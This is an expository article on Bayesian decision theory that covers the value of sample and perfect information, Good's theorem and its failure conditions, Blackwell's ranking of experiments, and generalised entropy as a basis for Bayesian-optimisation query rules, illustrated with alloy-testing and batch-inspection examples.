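# Choosing a final action after sequential queries, and how its expected loss yields the knowledge gradient and expected improvement

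## Queries first, then one final action

Bayesian decision theory uses probabilities and losses to analyze choices under uncertainty. In one of its standard problems, someone makes a limited number of measurements, one after another, and then commits to a single option whose merit depends on facts that the measurements have only partly settled. Engineers face this problem when they test prototypes before a production run, and chemists face it when they screen compounds before developing one of them. The measurements are valuable only insofar as they improve the final choice. If that choice will be the option with the lowest expected loss, we can calculate the value of each possible measurement before making it and use these values to decide what to measure next.

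These rules are used mostly in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the highest point of a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual problem as one where the function has no known helpful structure, each evaluation takes hours or costs money, and the budget is perhaps a few hundred evaluations. Tuning a neural network is a common example, since each evaluation requires training the network once.

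### The parts of the problem

Take a manufacturer that wants a strong alloy. It can afford twenty test castings, after which it must put one alloy into production for years. Each recipe is a *design*, written x when the manufacturer tests it and a when the manufacturer chooses it at the end. The *unknown function* f assigns to every design its true strength, f(x). Nobody can write f down, and the only way to learn about it is to cast a sample and pull it until it breaks. One such test is a *query*. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, model the result of a query at x as

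y = f(x) + ε,

where ε is a measurement error, normally distributed with mean zero and some variance s². If s is zero the query returns f(x) itself and counts as an *exact observation*. Deterministic computer simulations give exact observations; physical tests hardly ever do.

Before any casting, the manufacturer has some idea of which strengths are plausible. Bayesian statistics expresses that idea as a probability distribution over f, called the prior. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results so far, D, to give the *posterior*, the probability distribution over f after the data. After ten castings, the posterior for recipe 7, which the manufacturer has cast, might have a mean of 510 megapascals and a standard deviation of 5, while the posterior for recipe 12, which it has not cast, might have a mean of 530 and a standard deviation of 60.

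When the castings run out, one choice remains, the *terminal action*: the manufacturer picks the alloy to produce. The *action set* 𝒜 contains the terminal actions open to it. The *loss* ℓ(f, a) is a number for how bad action a is if f is the truth. Since strength is good, the simplest loss is ℓ(f, a) = −f(a), so that a stronger alloy carries a lower loss. The manufacturer does not know f and can only average the loss over the posterior. The *Bayes action* is the permitted action with the lowest average:

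a* = argmin over a in 𝒜 of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D ].

Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, build on the same definition and add, crediting the statistician Dennis Lindley, that whoever plans the queries should assume the terminal action will be the Bayes action. Without that assumption, a query has no definite value, because its value depends on what someone will do with the result.

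Under the loss −f(a), the expected loss of a design is minus its posterior mean, so the Bayes action is the design with the highest posterior mean. For the alloys that is recipe 12, which nobody has cast. Many manufacturers would balk at this, and one of two ways to accommodate them is to change the loss. Garnett (2023) explains in *Bayesian Optimization* that −f(a) makes the chooser indifferent to risk, so two designs with equal means are equally good, however uncertain one of them is. A cautious chooser can instead score each design by a concave function of its strength, which penalises a wide spread. Garnett considers risk neutrality often questionable but keeps it as the usual case, partly because it makes the mathematics simple. With either loss, the chooser still minimises an expected value. The usual defence of doing so is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which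 shows that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility, which is a loss with its sign reversed.

The other way is to shrink the action set. If company rules allow only alloys that the manufacturer has cast, the Bayes action moves from recipe 12 to recipe 7, even though the posterior and the loss stay the same. For Garnett, the choice between the two action sets depends on how much one trusts the model at untested designs. The choice also changes which queries are worth making. The standard query rule is the knowledge gradient when any design is allowed at the end, and expected improvement when only tested designs are allowed.

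### When only the last choice counts

Each test uses up one of the manufacturer's twenty castings, whether the sample is brittle or strong. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a row of slot machines, every trial also gives its own reward, and the usual aim is a high total. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast medical trials with cosmetics testing. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants need the cure themselves, so each patient who gets the worse treatment is a real loss. A cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, so how the rejected creams performed in testing is irrelevant.

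Two measures of regret capture the difference. With f(x) now standing for the average payoff of option x, x₁ to xₙ for the options tried, and a for the final recommendation, they are

simple regret = max f − f(a),

cumulative regret = Σₜ ( max f − f(xₜ) ).

Simple regret is the loss −f(a) plus max f, which does not depend on the queries or the final action a. Minimising expected simple regret is therefore the same as minimising the expected loss of the final action.

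Bubeck and colleagues proved that minimizing cumulative regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret in long runs. A strategy that keeps cumulative regret as low as possible tries each inferior option only about log n times in n trials, and in some problems its simple regret then shrinks no faster than a power of n. Spreading the trials evenly over the options makes simple regret shrink exponentially. For small and moderate n, however, they found that some strategies designed for cumulative regret gave better final recommendations than spreading the trials evenly. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to treat the two criteria separately, but it gives little support for testing every option equally often when only twenty trials are available.

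The same activity can be a search for one final action or a series of choices whose outcomes all matter. *Taking the Human Out of the Loop* (Shahriari, Swersky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a website to different visitors. The company may have a fixed number of test visitors and want to find the best version by the end, or it may be directing live traffic and want to lose as few sales as possible during the test. In some cases, a query is also a final action. In an interview with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, the statistician Howard Raiffa recalled the oil prospectors known as wildcatters, for whom drilling an exploratory well gathers information but may also strike oil.

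### How one query changes beliefs about every design

Twenty castings cannot cover every recipe, so the model of f has to treat the strength of one alloy as evidence about the strength of similar ones. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, a probability model of the whole function that gives the values at any finite list of designs, say five recipes, a joint normal distribution. That distribution is determined by an expected value, μ(x), for each design and a covariance, k(x, z), for each pair. The covariance is large when the two values are likely to lie above or below expectation together, so recipes that are nearly alike get a large covariance and very different ones get a covariance near zero. The covariance of a design with itself, k(x, x), is its variance, σ²(x). Because the model defines a joint distribution for every finite list of designs, it also covers a continuous range of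 recipes.

Suppose that μ and k describe the posterior after the data so far, and that a query at x now returns y. For any design z, whether or not anyone has tested it, the new mean and variance are

μ′(z) = μ(z) + [ k(z, x) / (k(x, x) + s²) ] · ( y − μ(x) ),

σ′²(z) = σ²(z) − k(z, x)² / (k(x, x) + s²).

The last factor in the first formula, y − μ(x), is the difference between the result and the model's prediction. The mean at z changes by this difference times a factor that grows with the covariance between z and x and shrinks as the noise increases. The covariances change similarly, to k′(z, w) = k(z, w) − k(z, x) k(x, w) / (k(x, x) + s²), and the next query can start from the updated values. These are the one-query case of the matrix formulas that Frazier and Garnett give for any number of observations.

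Suppose every design starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and two designs at distance d have covariance exp(−d²/2), a standard choice that Garnett uses for illustration. If a query returns y = 1.5, the updated beliefs are as follows, first for an exact observation and then for a noisy one with s = 1.

| Distance from the tested design | Mean, exact | Standard deviation, exact | Mean, noisy | Standard deviation, noisy |
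|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The exact result fixes the value of the tested design, raises its neighbour's mean most of the way to that value, and barely changes the distant design's mean. If the noise is as large as the prior uncertainty, each mean shifts half as far.

The observed value y appears in the formula for the mean but not the variance. Someone planning a query can therefore calculate beforehand how much uncertainty it will remove at each design, but cannot know which way the means will move. Before the query, μ′(z) is a normal random variable centred on the present mean μ(z), with standard deviation |k(z, x)| / √(k(x, x) + s²). Raiffa's co-author Robert Schlaifer named this the pre-posterior distribution. It matters because the terminal action will depend on the means after the query.

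All of this takes the covariance function and the noise variance as given. Any error in them carries over to the updated beliefs and to a query rule computed from those beliefs. Shahriari and colleagues judge that the choice of statistical model often matters far more than the choice of query rule.

### Early history

The study of sequential experiments began in earnest during the Second World War with Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, presented tests that end as soon as the evidence suffices, which can take far fewer observations than a test of fixed size. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, extended a general theory of decisions that covered both fixed and sequential experiments. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analysed a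 chooser who at each stage either stops and takes a definite action or pays for another observation. According to Raiffa, Wald used Bayesian rules mainly as a mathematical way to rule out bad procedures, and never used subjective probabilities to pick one. Raiffa and Schlaifer used subjective probabilities to make that choice in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In their scheme, the decision-maker chooses an experiment, chance supplies the result, the decision-maker chooses a terminal act, and chance reveals the true state of the world. Raiffa's typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown, and he saw sampling as a means to that decision.

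Harold Kushner brought these ideas to optimisation in papers of 1962 and 1964, modelling a function of one variable, observed with noise, as a Gaussian process. According to Garnett's history, Kushner considered the fully optimal sequence of queries virtually impossible to compute and used heuristics instead. Jonas Mockus, writing in 1972, also set the optimal sequence aside but kept the decision theory, choosing each query as if it were the last before the terminal action. V. R. Šaltenis had published a one-step rule of this kind in 1971, now called expected improvement, and had tested it on a Soviet mainframe with functions of up to 32 variables.

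### Three designs and one query

Looking one step ahead is exact when only one query is left, but the choice can be difficult even with three designs. The tester's beliefs about their values are as follows.

| Design | Tested? | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | no | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| C | no | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A is worth exactly 1.0. The beliefs about B and C are normal and independent, so k(B, C) = 0 and testing one doesn't change the belief about the other. The remaining query is exact, so it would replace the tested design's mean with its true value and reduce its standard deviation to zero. The terminal action a follows, with loss −f(a).

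If the tester had to act now, the Bayes action would be B, with an expected loss of −1.3. If only a tested design were permitted, it would be A, with a loss of −1.0. Testing A again would provide no new information. B has the highest mean and an 84 per cent chance of beating A, while C has the lowest mean and a 38 per cent chance. But C is more likely to be very good, with about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 2.0, compared with 1 per cent for B. Should the tester use the last query on B or C, and does the answer depend on whether an untested design may be chosen at the end?

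## What an observation is worth before the final choice

Before testing B or C, the tester can work out what each possible result would lead to. Raiffa and Schlaifer based the choice of experiments on such calculations and called the method *preposterior analysis*, because it involves analyzing the posterior before the data exist.

### Working backwards from the results

The tester starts by listing the results that a query could return, with the probability that present beliefs give to each. For every result y, the tester updates the posterior and finds the Bayes action under it. The tester then averages the expected losses of those actions, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtracts the average from the expected loss of acting now. The difference is the *value of information* of the query:

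V(x) = min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D ] − E_y[ min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D, y ] ].

The two terms differ only in when we choose the action. In the first term, we choose it before seeing y, so it must be the same for every result. In the second, we choose it after seeing y, so it can depend on y.

Suppose an inspector must pass or reject a batch of castings. The batch is sound with probability 0.8 and otherwise flawed. An ultrasonic scan is correct with probability 0.7 whether the batch is sound or flawed, and repeated scans err independently. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. Without a scan, the Bayes action is to pass the batch, with an expected loss of 0.2.

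| Scans | Readings | Probability | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Bayes action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | sound | 0.62 | 0.097 | pass | 0.097 |
| One | flawed | 0.38 | 0.368 | pass | 0.368 |
| Two | both sound | 0.41 | 0.044 | pass | 0.044 |
| Two | one of each | 0.42 | 0.200 | pass | 0.200 |
| Two | both flawed | 0.17 | 0.576 | reject | 0.424 |

With one scan, the probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.200, the same as with no scan, so the scan is worth nothing. The scan is informative, since a "flawed" reading nearly doubles the chance of a flaw, but the inspector would pass the batch after either reading. With two scans the average falls to 0.174, so the pair is worth 0.026.

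### Sample information and perfect information

Raiffa and Schlaifer called V(x) the *expected value of sample information*. The *expected value of perfect information* is the same difference for an imaginary query that reveals f completely:

V(perfect) = min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D ] − E[ min over a of ℓ(f, a) | D ].

For the inspector this is 0.2, because someone who knew the state of the batch would never decide wrongly.

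If any of designs A, B and C may be chosen at the end, the best choice now is B, with an expected value of 1.3. Someone who knew all three values would choose the largest, whose expected value is 1.498 by numerical integration over the beliefs about B and C. Perfect information is therefore worth about 0.20. It would usually leave the choice unchanged, since B is the best design with probability 0.63, C with probability 0.27 and A with probability 0.10. Switches to C supply about 0.18 of the 0.20, although C has the lowest mean of the three. No test or series of tests can be worth more than perfect information, because someone who knows f does at least as well as someone who has only measured it. If the cheapest useful test costs more than perfect information is worth, the tester needs no further analysis.

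### Why free information has no negative expected value

Let a₀ be the Bayes action before the query. Whatever result y comes back, the tester may still choose a₀, so the best action at that point has an expected loss no higher than that of a₀:

min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D, y ] ≤ E[ ℓ(f, a₀) | D, y ].

We now average both sides over y. The right side becomes E[ ℓ(f, a₀) | D ], the expected loss of acting now, because averaging over y removes the conditioning on y. The left side becomes the expected loss of querying first. V(x), the right side minus the left, is therefore never negative.

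The same argument shows that V(x) is zero exactly when a₀ remains a best action, perhaps tied with others, after every result that has positive probability. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides that uses this proof, gives the practical advice "Never decide today what you might postpone until tomorrow", provided that waiting adds no loss and might provide new information.

Philosophers call the result Good's theorem, after a note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on part of it, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that consulting the rest of the evidence is a free observation, and that a bettor who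 maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making it. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage proved one independently in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued in 1931 that a gambler's total expected gain over a series of bets is at least as high with more information as with less.

### Expected gains and actual results

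The theorem concerns the average over results, and a single result can raise the expected loss. If both scans read "flawed", the inspector's expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.424. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that a decision-maker should neither regret nor discard such an observation, because the data correct a prior that was misleadingly confident. He therefore measures the information in a result, as Raiffa and Schlaifer had, by comparing the old and new Bayes actions, both under the new beliefs. After two "flawed" readings, passing the batch would have an expected loss of 0.576 and rejecting it 0.424, so the readings are worth 0.153. This quantity is never negative, and its average over all results is again V(x), which here is 0.17 × 0.153 = 0.026.

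Even so, the scans may leave the inspector worse off. A batch that scans as "flawed" twice is still sound with probability 0.424, and if it is sound, an inspector who had made no scans would have passed it correctly. Over all cases, two scans turn a wrong decision into a right one with probability 0.098 and a right one into a wrong one with probability 0.072, and the difference is the 0.026. A few bad decisions after testing are therefore no evidence that the tests weren't worth making.

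### Where the premises can fail

The proof assumes that the tester will update by Bayes' theorem and then take the Bayes action. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the tester must also be certain of this beforehand. In his examples, a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows should not expect to gain from looking, and neither should a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. *Heresy in Decision Analysis*, a 1978 article in the journal *Decision Sciences*, objects on similar grounds to treating the later act as certain once the information is in. An analyst could instead assign a probability to each act the chooser might take.

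Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that this uncertainty is normal and that rational people ought to have it, since nobody can rule out a stroke or some other failure of reasoning. The effect of such a failure can be calculated in an example he uses to explain Good's argument. Horses A and B are equally likely to win, and a bet on either pays $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But A wins three times in four if it rains, and B wins three times in four if it is sunny. Rain and sun are equally likely, so an accurate weather forecast makes betting worth an expected 25 cents. If the bettor has a probability q of reading the forecast backwards and backing the wrong horse, at an expected loss of $1.25, the value of the forecast falls to 0.25 − 1.5q dollars, which is negative once q exceeds one sixth.

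Skyrms shows that the result holds even without Bayes' theorem, for any change of belief that the chooser regards as learning. This means that the chooser's current probability for a proposition, conditional on the change leaving them with probability r for it, is r. A bettor who may misread the forecast violates this condition.

For engineers, a wrong model is the more likely problem. Suppose the inspector's scanner is broken and reads "sound" or "flawed" at random, but the inspector still believes it is right 70 per cent of the time. The inspector expects two scans to reduce the average loss by 0.026. But both scans will read "flawed" a quarter of the time, and the inspector will then reject batches of which 80 per cent are sound. The average loss will rise from 0.20 to 0.35. The theorem still holds for the inspector's probabilities, but anyone who knew the scanner was broken would want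 to prevent the scans. Neth notes that Good saw in 1974 that his argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn more.

The proof also assumes one definite probability for each event. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Grünwald and Halpern, shows that ignoring relevant information can be better if a *set* of probability distributions represents the uncertainty. One reason is dilation, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities. Suppose one coin is fair and nothing is known about the bias of a second. The probability of heads on the fair coin is one half, but once someone learns whether the two coins landed alike, it could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer they receive. If a bet pays $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails, a chooser who judges bets by their worst case would accept it before the news and refuse it afterwards, and so would rather not hear the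 news. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed such cases in 2008. In a passage that Neth quotes, they say that the only theory of rational choice they know of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that is proper and countably additive. Proper means that the total probability is one, and countably additive means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up as those of finitely many do. They count this in the theory's favour. Neth thinks this point needs serious qualification, because he thinks that even such a Bayesian should sometimes refuse free data.

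The argument also assumes that a₀ remains available after the query. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film scene in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to make sure it works. Destructive tests likewise use up one-off prototypes, and slow tests can run past a deadline. A query may add actions without harm, since a₀ is still available. For example, if the rules allow only tested designs at the end, testing B adds B to the permitted actions, and the value of the query still cannot be negative.

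Looking can also change the loss itself. The simplest case is a fee, which the tester can subtract from V(x). Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a less obvious case, in which someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary of the novel would spoil the suspense by revealing the villain, so this reader rightly prefers to choose without seeing it. Good's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that an act has the same value whether or not the chooser has looked.

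An observation can also harm the person who makes it if other people react to it. Suppose that a firm wants to sell a used machine that is worth either 0 or 10 to the firm, with equal probability, and 2 more than that to a buyer. If neither side knows the machine's condition, the firm values it at 5 and the buyer at 7, and they might agree on a price of 6. If the buyer knows that the firm has inspected the machine, an offer to sell at 6 is a sign that the machine is bad, so the firm keeps a good machine and sells a bad one for perhaps 1. The firm's expected return falls from 6 to 5.5. If the buyer didn't know about the inspection, the expected return would rise to 8, because the firm could keep a good machine and sell a bad one for 6.

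In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a reliable predictor responds to a choice before it is made. She has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Skyrms adds the option of looking inside the closed box before choosing. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what it is evidence of, advises against looking. The chooser would take both boxes whatever was inside, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for this theory.

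Alloys and simulations behave the same whether or not anyone observes them, and engineers can usually write down what a test costs or destroys. So in design problems, the assumption most open to doubt is that the model is good enough to trust its updates.

### The value of repeated tests

In the inspector's example, a further scan is not always worth less than the one before. All the numbers below assume that the inspector orders the scans in advance and makes one decision at the end.

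| Number of scans | Expected loss | Value of all the scans | Added by the last scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.081 | 0.018 |

The odds on a sound batch start at 4 to 1, and each "flawed" reading divides them by 7/3. One such reading leaves odds of 1.7 to 1, which favour passing, while two reduce them to 0.73 to 1. The inspector will therefore reject only if "flawed" readings outnumber "sound" ones by at least two, which is impossible after one scan. The small rise at the fifth scan has a similar cause, since "flawed" readings can lead by exactly two only after an even number of scans. The amount each scan adds must eventually shrink, because the total can't exceed 0.2, the value of perfect information.

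DeGroot proved that, for any loss, the expected value of two observations equals the expected value of the first plus the expected value of the second given the first. Here the first scan is worth nothing by itself. The second is also worth nothing after a "sound" reading. After a "flawed" reading, which has probability 0.38, the second scan is worth 0.068, so the two scans together are worth 0.38 × 0.068, which is again 0.026. The first scan is useful only because it can lead to a reading after which a second scan is worth something. A rule that scores each scan as if it were the last would give the first scan a value of zero, and an inspector who followed that rule and had to pay even a small fee per scan would never begin.

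### Comparing experiments without knowing the loss

Some experiments are better than others for every purpose. A scan that is right 60 per cent of the time can't be more useful than one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because anyone with the better scanner can imitate the worse one by reversing a quarter of its readings at random. Statisticians call the imitation a *garbling*. In general, experiment Q is a garbling of experiment P if there are probabilities G(z | y), the same in every state of the world θ, such that

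Q(z | θ) = Σ_y G(z | y) P(y | θ).

In words, someone could produce the result of Q by taking the result of P and adding noise that depends on nothing else.

If Q is a garbling of P, then P is at least as valuable under every loss, since someone who observes P can add the noise and act as they would on Q. A theorem of David Blackwell gives the converse, that if P is at least as valuable as Q under every loss, then Q is a garbling of P. He set out the comparison in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein with showing that the comparison is equivalent to an earlier method when there are finitely many outcomes. It also gives a new proof and removes that restriction.

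The converse can be proved geometrically. Let the possible actions be the outcomes of Q, so that someone with Q can report what they see. Each strategy available to someone with P gives a probability of each report in each state. The set of these probabilities over all strategies is convex, because mixing two strategies at random gives another strategy. If Q is not a garbling of P, the probabilities produced by Q lie outside this set. A flat surface then separates them from it, and the coefficients of that surface define a loss under which Q does better than P.

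When neither experiment is a garbling of the other, the ranking depends on the loss. Suppose the inspector can use either one scan or an acid test, which never flags a sound batch but detects only 30 per cent of flawed ones. If either kind of mistake incurs a loss of 1, the acid test is worth 0.06 and the scan is worth 0. If the loss from passing a flawed batch rises to 4 and nothing else changes, the scan is worth 0.32 and the acid test 0.24.

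Blackwell's ranking compares averages, so the better experiment may often be less informative on a particular occasion. DeGroot gives an example with two states, in which an observation X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3 in one state and between 1 and 4 in the other. Two thirds of the time, X lands between 1 and 3 and leaves beliefs about the state unchanged. Otherwise it reveals the state. Learning only whether X exceeds 2 is a garbled version of observing X, so it is never worth more on average, but it always shifts beliefs to some degree.

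Blackwell's theorem implies that a more precise measurement of a design is worth at least as much as a noisier one under any loss, because the noisier measurement is a garbling of the more precise one. The theorem does not rank testing B against testing C, because the beliefs about them are independent and so neither test is a garbling of the other. Testing C would be worthless if the final choice were between A and B, and testing B would be worthless if it were between A and C.

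## The loss that remains as a measure of uncertainty

Both terms in the value of information are expected losses of a Bayes action, one before the query and one after it. We can therefore give every state of belief a number and compare the numbers. For any probability distribution p over the unknown function f, let

H(p) = min over a in 𝒜 of E_p[ ℓ(f, a) ],

where E_p is the average under p. H(p) is the loss that the tester still expects when choosing as well as p allows. DeGroot proposed in 1962 to measure uncertainty with functions of this kind. Huang and colleagues follow the statistician Philip Dawid in calling H the *generalised entropy*, because the ordinary entropy of information theory, introduced by Claude Shannon, is a special case.

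The casting inspector's belief is a single number q, the probability that the batch is flawed. Passing the batch has an expected loss of q and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − q, so H(q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q. It rises linearly from 0 at q = 0 to 0.5 at q = 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at q = 1.

### Why it falls on average

For a fixed action a, the expected loss E_p[ ℓ(f, a) ] is linear in p. If p is a mixture that gives weight λ to a distribution p₁ and weight 1 − λ to another, p₂, then for every a

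E_p[ ℓ(f, a) ] = λ E_p₁[ ℓ(f, a) ] + (1 − λ) E_p₂[ ℓ(f, a) ] ≥ λ H(p₁) + (1 − λ) H(p₂),

because no single action does better under p₁ than H(p₁), or better under p₂ than H(p₂). Since this holds for every action, it holds for the best one, and so H(p) ≥ λ H(p₁) + (1 − λ) H(p₂). Mathematicians call a function with this property *concave*. Neiswanger and colleagues explain the idea with a coin toss that decides whether p₁ or p₂ is the right distribution. Someone who hears how the coin landed should be less uncertain, on average, than someone who doesn't.

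Before a query, the present belief p is the average of the possible posteriors p_y, each weighted by the probability of its result y. Because H is concave, E_y[ H(p_y) ] ≤ H(p). This is Good's theorem again, but the graph of H also shows where the gain comes from. One scan takes the inspector from q = 0.2 to either 0.097 or 0.368. Both points lie on the straight left slope of the graph, so the average loss stays at 0.2. Two scans can take q to 0.576, on the far side of the peak, and the average loss then falls below 0.2. Information has value for this inspector only when the possible posteriors lie on both sides of the peak.

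### Four losses and their entropies

In the table, θ is the feature of f that the loss depends on, such as the strength of one alloy or the identity of the best one.

| Final action | Loss | Bayes action | Generalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a number a for θ | (θ − a)² | the mean of θ | the variance of θ |
| Name one possible value of θ | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | the most probable value | the probability of being wrong |
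| State a probability distribution r for θ | −log r(θ) | the tester's own distribution for θ | the Shannon entropy of θ |
| Choose a design a | −f(a) | the design with the highest posterior mean | minus that mean |

DeGroot derived the first three cases from their utilities. For squared error, the expected loss of stating a is

E[ (θ − a)² ] = Var(θ) + ( E[θ] − a )².

The second term is zero when a is the mean, so the expected loss equals the variance. Suppose a manufacturer must state the strength of recipe z, and its loss is the squared error. Under a Gaussian process, the formula for the updated variance implies that a query at x lowers the expected loss by k(z, x)² / (k(x, x) + s²), whatever the result. With the covariance of the earlier example, an exact test at distance 1 from z lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.63, while a test with noise s = 1 lowers it only to 0.82. Because these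 reductions do not depend on the results, the manufacturer could plan all twenty castings for this estimate in advance if the covariances and the noise are known.

Under zero-one loss, naming a value with probability p has expected loss 1 − p. The Bayes action is therefore to name the most probable value, and the remaining loss is the probability that this value is wrong.

Log loss needs one more step. Let p(θ) be the tester's probability for θ, and suppose that the tester reports a distribution r. The expected loss separates into two sums over the possible values of θ:

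E[ −log r(θ) ] = Σ p(θ) log( 1/p(θ) ) + Σ p(θ) log( p(θ)/r(θ) ).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from r to p. Since the natural logarithm of t never exceeds t − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only if r equals p. The tester therefore does best by reporting p, and the remaining loss is the first sum, the Shannon entropy. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

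The last row is the familiar case of the loss −f(a), and its entropy is −max μ.

### One scan under several losses

The inspector's first scan was worth nothing because the inspector would pass the batch after either reading, but the scan has value under other losses. For squared error and log loss, the inspector reports a probability of a flaw instead of passing or rejecting the batch. In the last row, the inspector passes or rejects as before, but the loss is 4 for passing a flawed batch and 1 for rejecting a sound one.

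| Loss | H before the scan | H after "sound" | H after "flawed" | Average H afterwards | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.200 | 0.097 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.233 | 0.143 | 0.017 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.722 | 0.459 | 0.949 | 0.645 | 0.077 |
| Missed flaw costs 4 | 0.800 | 0.387 | 0.632 | 0.480 | 0.320 |

The rows have different units, so only the zero can be compared directly with the other values. The graphs of the variance, q(1 − q), and the Shannon entropy are curved everywhere, so any reading that changes the inspector's belief lowers both quantities on average. The last row's graph has a kink like the first row's, but at q = 0.2, where the inspector's belief starts, and the two possible posteriors lie on opposite sides of it.

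Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, make precise how kinked measures of uncertainty relate to curved ones. Apart from scale, a choice between passing and rejecting depends only on a cutoff, the probability of a flaw at which the inspector is indifferent. The cutoff is 0.5 when both mistakes have the same loss and 0.2 when the loss from a missed flaw is 4 times the loss from a wrong rejection. With two possible states, every measure of uncertainty that arises from a decision is a weighted sum of the tents for different cutoffs. Equal weights on all cutoffs give a multiple of the variance. Weights of 1/(c(1 − c)) on cutoff c give the Shannon entropy, which puts the most weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1.

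A single scan helps exactly those inspectors whose cutoffs lie between 0.097 and 0.368, so an inspector with a cutoff of 0.5 gets no benefit. The fall of 0.077 bits is the sum of the benefits to all inspectors, using Shannon's weights. This total is a reasonable guide for a laboratory whose results will serve many unknown users, but it is misleading for someone who knows the cutoff and can run only one scan.

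Entropy looks better as a guide when the inspector can make more scans. The first three scans lower entropy by 0.077, 0.068 and 0.060 bits, so an inspector who followed it would begin scanning and could reach the second scan, which can change the decision. But that inspector would also pay a small fee for a last scan that could not change the decision.

### Negative uncertainty and its repair

The generalised entropy here is the negative of the highest posterior mean, which is a strange measure of uncertainty. For designs A, B and C it is −1.3. If the tester then learned that the three were worth exactly 1.0, 1.3 and 0.7, nothing would remain unknown, yet it would still be −1.3. It would also change if the tester measured every value from a different zero point, even though the tester would know no more or less than before.

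Frankel and Kamenica require a measure of uncertainty to equal what some decision-maker expects to lose by not knowing the state. They prove, for a finite number of states, that a function of belief meets this requirement if and only if it is concave and equals zero whenever the state is certain. They present this as essentially a restatement of a well-known result. The negative of the highest mean is concave but can be nonzero when the state is certain, so it does not qualify.

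The repair is to replace the loss −f(a) by the simple regret, max f − f(a). The generalised entropy becomes

min over a of E[ max f − f(a) | D ] = E[ max f | D ] − max μ.

For the three designs, the remaining expected loss is 1.498 − 1.3, or about 0.20, which is also the value of perfect information. This loss is never negative, and it is zero if the tester knows f.

The repair does not change the value of any query. It adds E[ max f | D ] to the entropy before the query and E[ max f | D, y ] to the entropy after it. A particular result can raise or lower the expected maximum, but the average over results is

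E_y[ E[ max f | D, y ] ] = E[ max f | D ],

so the added terms cancel for every x. The same step works for any loss. Subtracting the lowest loss that anyone could have achieved with full knowledge of f makes the entropy zero at certainty and leaves the value of every query as it was.

This cancellation requires that the benchmark not depend on the queries and that its expectation be finite. The first condition means that max f must be taken over all designs, even when the final choice is limited to tested ones. If the benchmark were the best tested design and the observations were exact, the regret would always be zero and no query would seem worthwhile. The second condition rules out log loss for a continuous quantity. The Shannon entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 is −0.27 bits, and it falls without limit as the standard deviation goes to zero. An exact test of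 B or of C would therefore give infinite information about the value of the tested design, so log loss on that value could not be used to rank the two tests.

Even after the repair, H measures only the uncertainty that matters for the final choice. If the tester were sure that B was the best of the three, the expected regret would be zero, no matter how uncertain B's value was.

### The expected fall as a rule for choosing queries

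Neiswanger and colleagues turn the generalised entropy into an *acquisition function*, a score for each possible query, and make the query with the highest score. Their score is the expected fall in H:

α(x) = H(p) − E_y[ H(p_y) ].

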